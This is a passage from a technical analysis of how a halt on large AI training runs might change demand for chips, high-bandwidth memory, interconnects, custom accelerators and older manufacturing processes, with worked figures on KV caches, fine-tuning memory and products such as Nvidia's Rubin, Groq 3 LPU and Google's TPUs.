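Chips that are inefficient at decode can still do it. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) gives the example of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX used them for training, and Anthropic later rented them to serve its customers. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both of Google's new chips can run various workloads.

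### Mixture-of-experts models, reasoning and long contexts

Many recent models use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, an early example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion per token. It does about as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model but needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one, because the next token might go to any expert.

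The design also makes batching harder. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them, so each expert receives 1/32 of the batch on average. The operator would need a batch of about 9,400 requests for each expert to receive an average of 295 tokens per step. Spreading the experts over many chips provides the memory for such a batch, but then every token has to travel to its experts and back in each of these layers.

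Reasoning models generate long working notes before they answer. The average output per question has grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens, according to Nvidia figures in TrendForce's *Why AI Inference Is Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (2026). The chip generates all these tokens during decode. On Llama 3 70B, 35,000 of them would add 11.5 gigabytes to the KV cache, more than eight times the cache of the 4,096-token conversation.

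Long documents and records of an agent's earlier work also enlarge the cache, but newer models store it far more compactly. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, uses about 14 kilobytes per token, 1/24 as much as Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores about 5 kilobytes per token. At each step it reads about 0.65 kilobytes per token, plus a fixed number of entries that a small component called an indexer selects.

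With these savings, the best current designs need less memory for each conversation than Llama 3 70B does. The savings are also large enough to change what limits decode. At 128,000 tokens of context, reading the cache took less than half of decode time for three of the four indexer-based models examined in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*. At a million tokens, the paper estimates that it would still take 94% of decode time for Kimi K3 and 67% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

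Engineers could add some of these improvements to existing models during a halt. The Chinese developer Z.ai converted its GLM-5 model to indexer-based attention through further training. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for such training would allow a model that uses 49 billion parameters per token to be trained on about 340 billion tokens, though a run of that size would still need approval.

Other methods need no training, so a training threshold wouldn't affect them. In the main experiment of *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, a prompt instructed models to identify the part of a long text to use next, and the software skipped the rest of the cache. This cut estimated decode time by 24% for Gemma, with a 1.4 percentage point drop in accuracy, and by 13% for Qwen, with a 2.1 point drop. The skipped entries stay in memory, so the method reduces the memory bandwidth needed but not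 the capacity.

### Memory for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has the same steps as other training, so it is mostly limited by arithmetic. It also takes far more memory than inference. With Adam, a common optimiser, each parameter needs about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients.

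Some training programs store gradients in 32 bits, which raises the total to 18 bytes per parameter. At that rate, the total for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is 6,120 gigabytes, according to Narayanan's slides on large-scale training.

The hospital with the discharge letters needed as much computation to fine-tune its 70-billion-parameter model as one H100 does in about 45 hours. But at 16 bytes per parameter, fine-tuning takes 1,120 gigabytes of memory, which would fill 14 H100s before counting any activations. In practice the hospital might rent 16 for about three hours.

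It could also leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), places two thin tables of new parameters beside each large one. A square table with 8,192 rows holds 67 million parameters, while two thin tables of width 16 hold about 262,000 in total, or 0.4% as many. Only the new parameters need gradients and optimiser records.

If the add-ons came to 0.5% of the model, they would take 5.6 gigabytes on top of the model's 140, and two H100s could hold everything with 14 gigabytes left for activations. Compressing the frozen parameters to 4 bits each would bring the total to about 41 gigabytes, which would fit on one H100. The arithmetic falls by only about a third, because every token still has to pass forwards and backwards through the whole model.

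A group of chips that can run a model can therefore usually fine-tune it with an add-on, so allowing fine-tuning during a halt would create little demand for hardware built specially for training.

### Links between chips

Training needs fast links between chips because every copy of the model must have the same parameters after each step. Suppose 16,000 H100s train Llama 3 70B on batches of 16 million tokens, with each of 1,000 copies of the model split across 16 chips. At 40% of rated speed, the arithmetic for one step takes about 1.1 seconds. In the method Narayanan describes, the chips exchange four bytes of gradient and two bytes of updated value for each parameter. Each chip handles a sixteenth of the model, so it sends about 26 gigabytes per step.

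Over a network link of 50 gigabytes a second, this takes about half a second, and engineers can keep the chips calculating during much of that time. A link ten times slower would take more than five seconds and leave the chips idle most of the time. The chips would also have to wait for the slowest link in the cluster. The 16 chips that share a copy need even faster links, because they exchange partial results within each layer. AMD's *Parallelism strategies for distributed training* also recommends faster links for any training that splits individual tables of parameters between chips.

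In inference, separate copies of a model can serve different customers without exchanging data. Only the chips that share a copy have to communicate, and their messages are short during decode. Eight H100s sharing Llama 3 70B exchange results twice in each layer, or about 160 times per token. For one request, each message is about 16 kilobytes, which an H100's links can carry in 0.04 microseconds.

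Almost all the time in each exchange between chips is the delay before a message arrives. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, the 160 exchanges would add 1.6 milliseconds to the 5.2 that the chips spend reading parameters. At 100 microseconds they would add 16 milliseconds, and the user would receive tokens less than a third as fast as at 10 microseconds. Extra bandwidth would save almost no time, which is why Ma and Patterson put low delay ahead of bandwidth for decode.

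Google designed its two networks accordingly. The training network can connect more than 134,000 chips, while the inference chips form groups of up to 1,152. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that in a group of 1,024 chips, a message between the two most distant would pass through 16 links in the older layout, which the training chip still uses, and seven in the inference chip's new layout.

Inference still uses a lot of bandwidth within each group of chips, especially when large batches pass through a mixture-of-experts model. Vahdat reports that Google doubled the link bandwidth of its inference chip over the previous generation. A buyer who gave up large training runs would probably keep paying for fast links inside each group, but would have much less use for the network that joins tens of thousands of chips.

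| Workload | Arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Usually sets the speed | 16–18 bytes per parameter, plus activations | Moderate need | High bandwidth across thousands of chips |
| Full fine-tuning | Usually sets the speed | 16–18 bytes per parameter, plus activations | Moderate need | High bandwidth within a small group |
| Fine-tuning with an add-on | Usually sets the speed | Slightly more than the model, plus activations | Moderate need | Few links, or none if one chip holds the model |
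| Prefill | Usually sets the speed | Model and KV cache | Moderate need | High bandwidth within a group |
| Decode, many short conversations | Well used in large batches | Model and many small caches | Usually sets the speed | Low delay within a group |
| Decode, long conversations | Often mostly idle | Large caches limit the number of users | Usually sets the speed, less so with indexers | Low delay within a group |
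| Decode, mixture of experts | Low for the model's size | Every expert, used or not | High need unless batches are very large | Low delay and high bandwidth within a larger group |

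## Would the surviving demand need less high-bandwidth memory?

Generating answers takes a lot of fast memory, so a move from training to inference ought to favour HBM. But HBM is expensive and was in short supply in 2026, which gives chip designers a reason to use less of it. Ma and Patterson find that a gigabyte of HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, while the price of DDR4, an ordinary server DRAM, fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect HBM and DDR4 prices to keep diverging in the long run.

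### Per chip, per system and per token

A forecast of "less HBM" can mean that each chip carries less, that each installed system carries less, or that an operator needs less for every token it serves. A memory maker's sales depend on the total:

total HBM = number of chips × HBM per chip

total HBM = tokens per second × HBM needed per token per second.

HBM per chip can fall while the total stays the same. Nvidia planned to use 12-die HBM stacks in its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, but is moving to eight-die stacks because memory costs have risen, according to *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026). With the same dies, the change cuts capacity by a third but doesn't cut bandwidth, which depends on the connections to the stack. Nvidia has also tested versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing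 lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, attributes the leaner designs to the HBM shortage and notes that buyers may have to reconsider how many GPUs they need. A model and its caches that fill 20 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of HBM each would fill 30 GPUs with 192 gigabytes each. Each chip would have a third less HBM, but the system would have the same total.

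A GPU's memory bandwidth can be cut without reducing the amount of HBM it uses. Nvidia lowered the published memory bandwidth of the current Rubin GPU in autumn 2026, as Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The figure fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second, but a rack of 72 GPUs kept its 20.7 terabytes of HBM, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

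The amount of HBM needed per token depends heavily on how customers use the model. In the earlier example of eight H100s, the operator needs 43 megabytes of HBM for each token per second when conversations are short and 1.3 gigabytes when they are long. That thirtyfold difference is much larger than any saving a designer could make by leaving out a few memory dies.

The table lists the main designs that avoid or reduce HBM, with the Rubin GPU for comparison.

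| Design | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | Training and inference | In production |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX, original design | GDDR7 | 128 GB | 2 TB/s | Prefill | Off the roadmap since March 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX, new design | HBM4 | 168 GB | Not published | Prefill | Production reportedly planned for early 2027 |
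| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | Part of decode | In full production since August 2026 |
| Qualcomm AI200 card | LPDDR | 768 GB | Not published | Inference | Announced in 2025 for sale in 2026 |
| High-bandwidth flash (one stack) | Flash | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s (reading) | Parameters and other fixed data | In development |

### Prefill without HBM

Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a GPU for prefill. It would use GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, which costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. The chip would do 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and read 2 terabytes per second, so its balance point was 10,000 operations per byte. With 4-bit parameters, a chip reaches that point when it processes 2,500 tokens at once. A long prompt supplies that many, but decode would need 2,500 simultaneous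 requests.

The CPX, which uses neither HBM nor the advanced packaging that goes with it, would cost about a quarter as much to make as a Rubin GPU, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in The Decoder's *Nvidia's Rubin CPX could force AMD back to the drawing board*. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Inference Needs A Mix-And-Match Memory Strategy* used this design to argue that operators could reduce the HBM needed per request by moving prefill to GDDR and keeping HBM for decode.

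The reasoning is sound, but the Rubin CPX never reached the market in that form. Early in 2026, Digital Today reported industry doubts that GDDR7 had enough capacity and bandwidth for prefill in real data centres, or that enough of it would be available. Nvidia left the chip out of its roadmap in March (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*). Ian Buck, a vice-president at Nvidia, said the company had postponed the idea rather than dropped it (Wccftech, *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*).

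Later in the year, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Nvidia had restarted the Rubin CPX project with 168 gigabytes of HBM4 per chip. 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, published on Wallstreetcn, puts production in the first quarter of 2027. Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* also reports the switch from GDDR7 to HBM4 and a launch in early 2027. Since HBM needs an interposer, Nvidia would have to redesign the chip, and the new version would need the packaging work that the original avoided.

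According to Kuo, Nvidia recommends one CPX for each Rubin GPU. That pair has 456 gigabytes of HBM, 21% less than two Rubin GPUs. A pair with the slower GDDR7 version of the CPX would have had 50% less than two Rubin GPUs. With either version, the customer buys less HBM only if the CPX replaces a GPU they would otherwise have bought. A customer who added a new CPX to every Rubin GPU already ordered would buy 58% more HBM.

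### Decode from SRAM

The Groq 3 LPU has no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It keeps its data in 500 megabytes of SRAM, which it reads nearly eight times as fast as a Rubin GPU reads its HBM. Nvidia obtained the design from the start-up Groq in a deal that TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) values at $20 billion, and sells the chips in racks of 256, called LPX. NVIDIA (2026) announced full production on 24 August. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* names the first customers as the cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave and the developer SpaceXAI.

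The chip's weakness is capacity. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which would fill

500 ÷ 0.5 = 1,000 LPUs

or

500 ÷ 288 ≈ 1.7 Rubin GPUs.

In practice that means four LPX racks or two GPUs. The GPUs would have 76 gigabytes left for KV caches, while the four racks, with 1,024 chips between them, would have 12 gigabytes. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* quotes an analyst's figure of 600 watts per LPU but could not confirm it. At that figure, 1,000 LPUs would use 600 kilowatts, while two Rubin GPUs use at most 4.6 kilowatts.

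In return, the operator gets much higher speed. An LPU can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, while a Rubin GPU takes 15 milliseconds. One LPX rack would easily hold a smaller model such as Gemma 4 31B, which takes up 31 gigabytes at 8 bits. Nvidia reported 3,400 tokens a second on that model with 100,000 tokens of context, four times the speed of the nearest competitor. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Nvidia's result came from a private test service, while the competing results came from services open to customers. Gemma 4 31B is also only about a thirtieth the size of the model in the calculation above.

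For large models, Nvidia divides each layer between LPUs and GPUs. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and contains the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. As jianyuh (2026) explains in *Nvidia Inference*, attention depends on the growing KV cache, so it stays on the GPUs with their HBM. The feed-forward part depends only on the current token and fixed parameters, so it can run on LPUs. For every token, data travels from the GPUs to the LPUs and back in each of these layers. The system alternates between batches so that both kinds of chip spend less time idle.

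LPUs can also run a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model on the GPUs then checks all the guesses together. A draft model with 8 billion 8-bit parameters would fit on 16 LPUs. NVIDIA describes both arrangements as extensions of a system whose GPUs still do all the prefill.

Nvidia projects that adding LPX will give up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, an older system, for very large models. A fairer comparison is between Rubin with and without LPX. Nvidia projects up to five times the GB200's revenue per megawatt for Rubin alone and up to ten times with LPX, so the LPUs contribute about a factor of two.

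Whether the LPUs reduce HBM sales depends on what limits the buyer. According to early estimates in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early*, Foxconn, which assembles the racks, was due to deliver 6,000 LPX racks in 2026, compared with 12,000 racks of 72 Rubin GPUs each. The GPU racks would contain about 248 petabytes of HBM, and customers would still buy all of it if they bought the LPX racks in addition to the GPU racks.

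But many data centres have a fixed supply of power. At the figures above, the LPUs in one rack draw about 154 kilowatts and the GPUs in one rack draw up to 166. A customer with no spare power would have to give up nearly one GPU rack for each LPX rack. A site with one LPX rack for every two GPU racks would therefore have about a third less HBM than a GPU-only site with the same power supply.

### LPDDR and flash

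Ma and Patterson compare high-bandwidth flash (HBF), HBM4 and two kinds of ordinary DRAM, DDR5 and LPDDR5. DDR5 is used in servers, while LPDDR5 was designed for phones and is now also common in AI hardware. The last two columns of the table show what their approximate figures imply for the trillion-parameter model.

| Memory | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Power | Read delay | Write endurance | Units to hold 500 GB | Combined bandwidth |
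|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBF stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | Under 80 W | Microseconds | Low | 1 | 1.6 TB/s |
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 10–100 ns | High | 11 | 18 TB/s |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 10–100 ns | High | 8 | 0.4 TB/s |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W | 10–100 ns | High | 32 | 1.6 TB/s |

One HBF stack or 32 LPDDR5 modules could read all 500 gigabytes only about three times a second. If every token needs every parameter, a single user would get about three tokens a second, which is too slow for chat. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 50 billion parameters per token requires reading only 25 gigabytes for each token, which raises the limit to about 65 tokens a second. Serving many users at once requires reading more of the experts at each step.

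LPDDR accelerators are therefore most attractive for large models with modest traffic, or for work that isn't urgent, such as processing documents overnight. Qualcomm's AI200 card would hold the trillion-parameter model with 268 gigabytes to spare. Qualcomm had not yet revealed the details of its design, according to Semiconductor Engineering, but if the card used modules like those in the table, it would have 48 of them and read about 2.4 terabytes a second, roughly an eighth of the Rubin GPU's speed.

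Flash also wears out with rewriting. A flash cell stores data as trapped electric charge, and each rewrite damages the insulation that traps it. A model's parameters still suit flash, because an operator writes them once and then only reads them. They would suit it even better under a halt, because operators would replace their models less often. Software can also hide much of the read delay by requesting the next layer's parameters before the processor needs them.

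A KV cache, by contrast, grows with every token. In the earlier example with short conversations, eight H100s add 14,800 tokens a second to their caches at 328 kilobytes per token, or 4.9 gigabytes a second. That would fill an HBF stack every 105 seconds, or about 820 times a day. If each cell survived 10,000 rewrites, a generous assumption for dense flash, the stack would wear out in 12 days.

With a more compact cache, such as Kimi K3's at 14 kilobytes per token, the same stack would last longer, about nine months. That estimate leaves out prompts, which also go into the cache. An agent that reads a large body of code to change a few lines adds far more tokens through prefill than through decode. Ma and Patterson conclude that HBF can hold parameters and slowly changing reference material, such as a collection of web pages or a company's code, but that a system will still need ordinary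 DRAM or HBM for the rest.

SK Hynix is preparing for this division of labour. *SK Hynix looks beyond HBM as inference workloads diversify* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company helped develop HBF, which the American flash maker SanDisk first proposed, and showed the technology at a conference in California in September 2026. A month later, *SK Hynix bets on high-bandwidth flash to tackle AI memory bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reported that the company is interested in HBF because AI agents produce more data than operators can afford to keep in HBM and DRAM. If so, HBF would mainly hold data that would never have gone into HBM, and its sales would not reduce sales of HBM.

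At the September event, SK Hynix also showed processing-in-memory, which places small processors inside the memory dies so that data hardly has to move. Ma and Patterson estimate that it offers five to ten times the standard bandwidth per watt. But software has to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact, which means at least 7,800 pieces for the trillion-parameter model. Ma and Patterson consider this approach more plausible for phones than for data centres. They prefer to put the processor on a separate die close to the memory. One version builds it into the base of an HBM stack, which would save power but still use HBM.

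### What a fleet that only served models would buy

Parameters take up little of the HBM in a large system, which weakens the case for falling demand, because that case rests mostly on moving them out of HBM. One copy of the trillion-parameter model occupies 2.4% of the 20.7 terabytes in a Rubin rack. The other 20.2 terabytes could hold the caches for about 1,440 conversations of a million tokens each, if the caches were as compact as Kimi K3's. Moving the parameters to SRAM or flash would make room for only 36 more conversations.

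The share rises to 22% of the HBM if the operator divides the rack into nine groups of eight GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. Moving parameters out of HBM also frees memory bandwidth, which can matter more than space when conversations are short. For long conversations, HBM demand depends mainly on the number of active users and the size of their caches.

Operators can reduce that demand by moving idle caches to other memory. A cache is idle while an agent waits for a program to finish or a person reads an answer. Nvidia's GPU racks also contain 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, more than two and a half times their HBM, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. This memory is attached to the rack's CPUs, each of which can read it at up to 1.2 terabytes a second. At that speed, a million-token cache of 14 gigabytes could return to the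 GPU in about 12 milliseconds. If conversations were active only a quarter of the time, the same HBM could serve up to four times as many.

Caches that sit unused for hours can go to flash drives instead. TrendForce's *2026 Trends* (2026) forecasts that this will increase demand for drives, and that agents will increase demand for the memory attached to ordinary processors. Drives wear out too, but writing a cache once per pause wears them far less than writing each token as it appears.

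If a halt eliminated orders for training chips, it would also ease the HBM shortage that led Nvidia to test smaller amounts for Rubin Ultra. Designers could then put more memory on each chip, which would tend to keep HBM per chip high at first. Google's inference chip already has a third more HBM than its training chip.

The chips that companies already own would reduce new HBM sales. Suppose an operator had 300 racks of Rubin GPUs and, with no more training to do, wanted one LPX rack for every two GPU racks. It would buy 150 LPX racks, which contain no HBM, before it needed any more GPUs. Operators with older GPUs might not be able to do this, because Nvidia designed LPX to work with the Rubin generation.

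After that adjustment, and assuming the products and prices of late 2026, HBM per new accelerator would probably stay the same or fall by up to a third. It would stay the same if buyers mostly wanted ordinary GPUs or custom chips with plenty of HBM. It would fall by a third if power were scarce and a third of new racks were LPX or something similar. If buyers also replaced half of the remaining GPUs with the new CPX, the fall would be nearly one half, but both products would have to succeed. In any of these cases, HBM per token would probably fall more than HBM per chip, since operators would have strong reasons to compress caches and move idle ones out of HBM.

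Growth in use could make up for this. If operators needed a third less HBM for the same inference work, that work would have to grow by 50% for HBM demand to return to its previous level. That would take a little over two years at 20% growth a year, or about five months at the 2.5-fold annual growth used in the earlier calculation.

LPDDR and DDR would gain soonest, because both are already in the racks that Nvidia sells. Nvidia lists 12 terabytes of DDR5 in each LPX rack, beside only 128 gigabytes of SRAM, so the 6,000 racks expected in 2026 would use 72 petabytes of DDR5. Flash drives would also gain as operators stored more caches. But most of this memory would supplement HBM, because active caches would stay in HBM. A larger shift would require LPDDR accelerators to win customers with heavy traffic, or high-bandwidth flash (HBF) to reach the market and replace HBM for storing model parameters.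 Neither had happened by late 2026, so if a halt began in 2027, HBM would at first remain the main working memory for large models.

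## Would buyers turn to custom chips and older manufacturing processes?

A change in demand could also affect who designs the chips and which factories make them. Custom chips (ASICs) are accelerators designed for one company's work or one kind of work. Several large AI companies already use them, so a halt would change the pace of an existing trend.

### Custom chips in late 2026

Google's TPUs are by far the most common custom chips. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, the American company that helps Google design them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The combined computing power of these shipments grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer TPUs are more powerful.

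Google's share of the market has probably changed less than these figures suggest. Google accounted for 22% of the H100-equivalents that the main suppliers shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025 (976,000 of 4.5 million), according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia had 66%, and Amazon and AMD had about 5% each. If total shipments then kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they reached about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Google's share was still 22%.

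Forecasts of TPU shipments for 2028 differ widely. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives Google's projections as 4.3 million chips in 2026 and more than 35 million in 2028. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* gives almost the same figure for 2026 but only 7 million for 2028. At the third-quarter rate, shipments would be 3.2 million a year.

The other large companies are further behind. Trainium chips made up most of Amazon's 221,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025. Microsoft and Meta have their own chips, Maia and MTIA, but make far fewer than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 Meta agreed to deploy 3 gigawatts of MTIA chips by the end of 2028, with the first deliveries in the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

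Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in the summer of 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. OpenAI is contractually committed to deploying 1.3 gigawatts of its chips in 2027. Peddie puts Anthropic's order for a million TPUs at slightly over 1 gigawatt, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. If OpenAI's chips need about as much power, it has committed to deploying roughly 1.3 million of them in 2027.

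Of these companies, only Google currently sells separate custom chips for training and inference. Amazon used to develop a separate inference line, Inferentia, but now offers Trainium for both. Microsoft designed its newest chip, the Maia 200, for inference and has no equivalent chip for training. Nvidia sells the same GPUs for both, and adds the LPU, and soon the CPX, for parts of inference.

Even Google doesn't strictly separate training chips from inference chips. In November 2026 it announced the TPU 8tx, which uses the same silicon as its training chip, the TPU 8t. Google intends the 8tx mainly for confidential inference by governments and regulated companies, and for some small-scale training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. If a halt ended demand for large training clusters, Google could presumably put the processors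 it had already ordered into systems like this one.

### When a custom design pays

A company that designs a chip has to pay engineers, write software and buy masks, the patterned plates through which a factory prints each layer of the chip. All this comes before the first chip is ready. If F is that fixed cost, N the number of chips the company uses, and s the saving on each chip compared with buying GPUs for the same work, the design pays when

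N × s > F.

Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, provide data from which s can be estimated. They compared Google's previous TPU, Ironwood, with Nvidia's B200 on the model Qwen3.5 397B, using 8-bit arithmetic. When each user received 20 tokens a second, one Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens a second in total and one B200 processed 8,903. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour to own and run, and that at this cost it processes 76.7% more tokens per dollar. The same work on B200s would therefore cost

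$1.03 × 1.767 = $1.82 an hour.

The saving per chip is $0.79 an hour, or about $27,700 over four years of constant use. If designing the chip cost $1 billion, an invented round figure, the design would pay for itself after about 36,000 chips. Broadcom ships that many TPUs in roughly four days. A company that needed only 10,000 chips would lose more than $700 million.

This estimate of s is close to the best case, and for some work the saving is zero or negative. At 100 tokens a second per user, an outside buyer of Ironwood would save only 19%. Nvidia's chips still lead when they use 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks, although using it reduces the quality of answers. Nvidia's chips also gave about 30% more performance per dollar at medium response times when prefill and decode ran on separate GPUs in a 72-GPU rack, an arrangement that Google's software for outside customers did not yet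 support well.

A halt would reduce N at first. In the earlier example, where inference grows by 20% a year, annual chip purchases fall from about 13 million H100-equivalents to 4 million. A custom design would then have to stay in production more than three times as long to sell the same number.

Frozen models would help with this only for designs that depend closely on a particular model. A TPU can run almost any model, so it becomes obsolete mostly because better chips appear. A halt on training would not prevent that unless it also banned research into better AI chips.

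The saving might shrink as well. TSMC manufactures both the Ironwood and the B200, and both use HBM and advanced packaging, so the difference in hourly cost is probably mostly Nvidia's profit margin. If orders fell, Nvidia could accept a smaller margin. If the hourly cost of a B200 fell 20%, Google's saving would drop from 79 cents to about 43.

Existing designs have an advantage over new ones because Google and Amazon have already spent F on them and will keep making a chip as long as each unit saves money. A new variant can also be cheap to design. The TPU 8i Max consists of two TPU 8i inference chips in one package, and Google says this modular approach produces specialised systems in months instead of years.

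Google can also raise N by selling TPUs to others. Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) reports that its TPU business has nearly 100 customers. Google started delivering TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue from these sales in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. A halt would therefore probably leave custom chips with at least their present share of a smaller market, but discourage companies from starting new designs.

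### A chip that runs only one model

The exception might be chips that depend on a single model. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds a model's parameters into the chip. Its first product, the HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

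The HC1 stores the model's parameters in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are fixed when the factory prints the chip's wiring. The chip does the arithmetic beside the stored parameters, so it never fetches them from HBM. A small amount of SRAM holds the KV cache and any LoRA add-ons, so owners can still fine-tune the model to some extent. TSMC makes the HC1 on its 6-nanometre process, several generations behind the newest, and Taalas lists its area as 815 square millimetres, about as large as a single die can be.

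The chip generates 16,960 tokens a second for one user, about 48 times as many as Nvidia's B200, according to TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (2026). But a GPU can serve hundreds of users at once, so single-user speed exaggerates the chip's advantage. Taalas compared costs with a B200 configured for maximum total output and found a smaller advantage, 0.75 cents per million tokens against the B200's 3.79.

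At those figures, an HC1 that ran at full speed all year would generate about 536 billion tokens and save roughly $16,300. To build in a new model, Taalas changes two of the chip's more than 100 layers, which takes about two months. If each change cost $5 million (another invented figure) and customers wanted a new model every year, Taalas would need to sell about 310 chips per model for the savings to cover the cost. If customers kept the model for four years, 77 chips would be enough.

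An HC1 could still become obsolete under a halt, because developers could, with permission, train better models the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Training that model on about 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. A halt would freeze the largest models, but those are much too big for one chip.

Taalas's second chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need 50 of these chips, and since each would hold different parameters, Taalas would have to make 50 different pairs of masks. The expense could still be worthwhile for a model that millions of people used for years, but nobody has yet built such a system.

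Long conversations are another difficulty, because at 16 bits Llama 3.1 8B adds 131 kilobytes to its KV cache for every token. A cache of 131,072 tokens would take 17 gigabytes, and even the 500 megabytes of SRAM on a Groq 3 LPU would hold fewer than 4,000 tokens. Taalas also compressed the parameters to between 3 and 6 bits each, which clearly makes the model worse according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor who worked on the compression.

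AMD plans to use Taalas chips beside its own GPUs, which have plenty of HBM. Like LPUs, the Taalas chips could plausibly run a small draft model for a large one. If the large model never changed, the draft model wouldn't have to change either. TrendForce expects such chips to be used for stable models with many users, while GPUs remain dominant elsewhere.

### The case for older processes

Moving to a newer process shrinks some parts of a chip a lot and others hardly at all. By TSMC's figures, about 1.8 times as much logic fits into the same area at 5 nanometres as at 7, and about 1.6 times as much at 3 nanometres as at 5. Arithmetic circuits therefore take nearly three times as much space at 7 nanometres as at 3.

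SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. A one-bit cell covers 0.027 square micrometres on TSMC's 7-nanometre process and 0.021 on both its 5-nanometre process and the main version of its 3-nanometre process. The cells for 500 megabytes would take up 108 square millimetres at 7 nanometres and 84 at 5 or 3. A chip that is mostly SRAM therefore gains little from being made at 3 nanometres, where wafers cost much more.

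Decode also leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Suppose a chip has the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, 19.2 terabytes a second, and serves 64 requests at once using 8-bit parameters. It does 128 operations for each byte of parameters it reads, so it can use at most about 2,460 trillion operations a second, or 14% of Rubin's 8-bit speed. At 7 nanometres, circuits with that capacity would fit in about 40% of the area that Rubin's arithmetic circuits occupy. Other chips would have to handle prefill.

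Some companies already sell AI chips made on older processes. Cerebras makes a processor out of an entire wafer on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM and no HBM. OpenAI has agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing over three years, in a deal worth more than $20 billion, according to TrendForce. The deal is much stronger evidence of demand than Taalas's demonstration chip. But holding a trillion parameters at 4 bits each would take twelve of these wafers, so customers pay a high price for speed.

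Huawei sells accelerators that use HBM and are made on processes of about 7 nanometres, because American export controls prevent it from using TSMC's newest ones. Its 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 were about 3% of the total. Chinese customers buy them partly because their access to Nvidia's best chips is restricted, so these sales are weak evidence of what buyers with a free choice would do.

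### Why power favours newer processes

TSMC's moves from 7 to 5 nanometres and from 5 to 3 each cut the power that logic needs at the same speed by roughly 30%, so the same logic uses about twice as much power at 7 nanometres as at 3. The power needed to read HBM depends mostly on the memory, so it changes much less. If logic accounted for 30% of a system's power at 3 nanometres, the whole system would use about 30% more power at 7.

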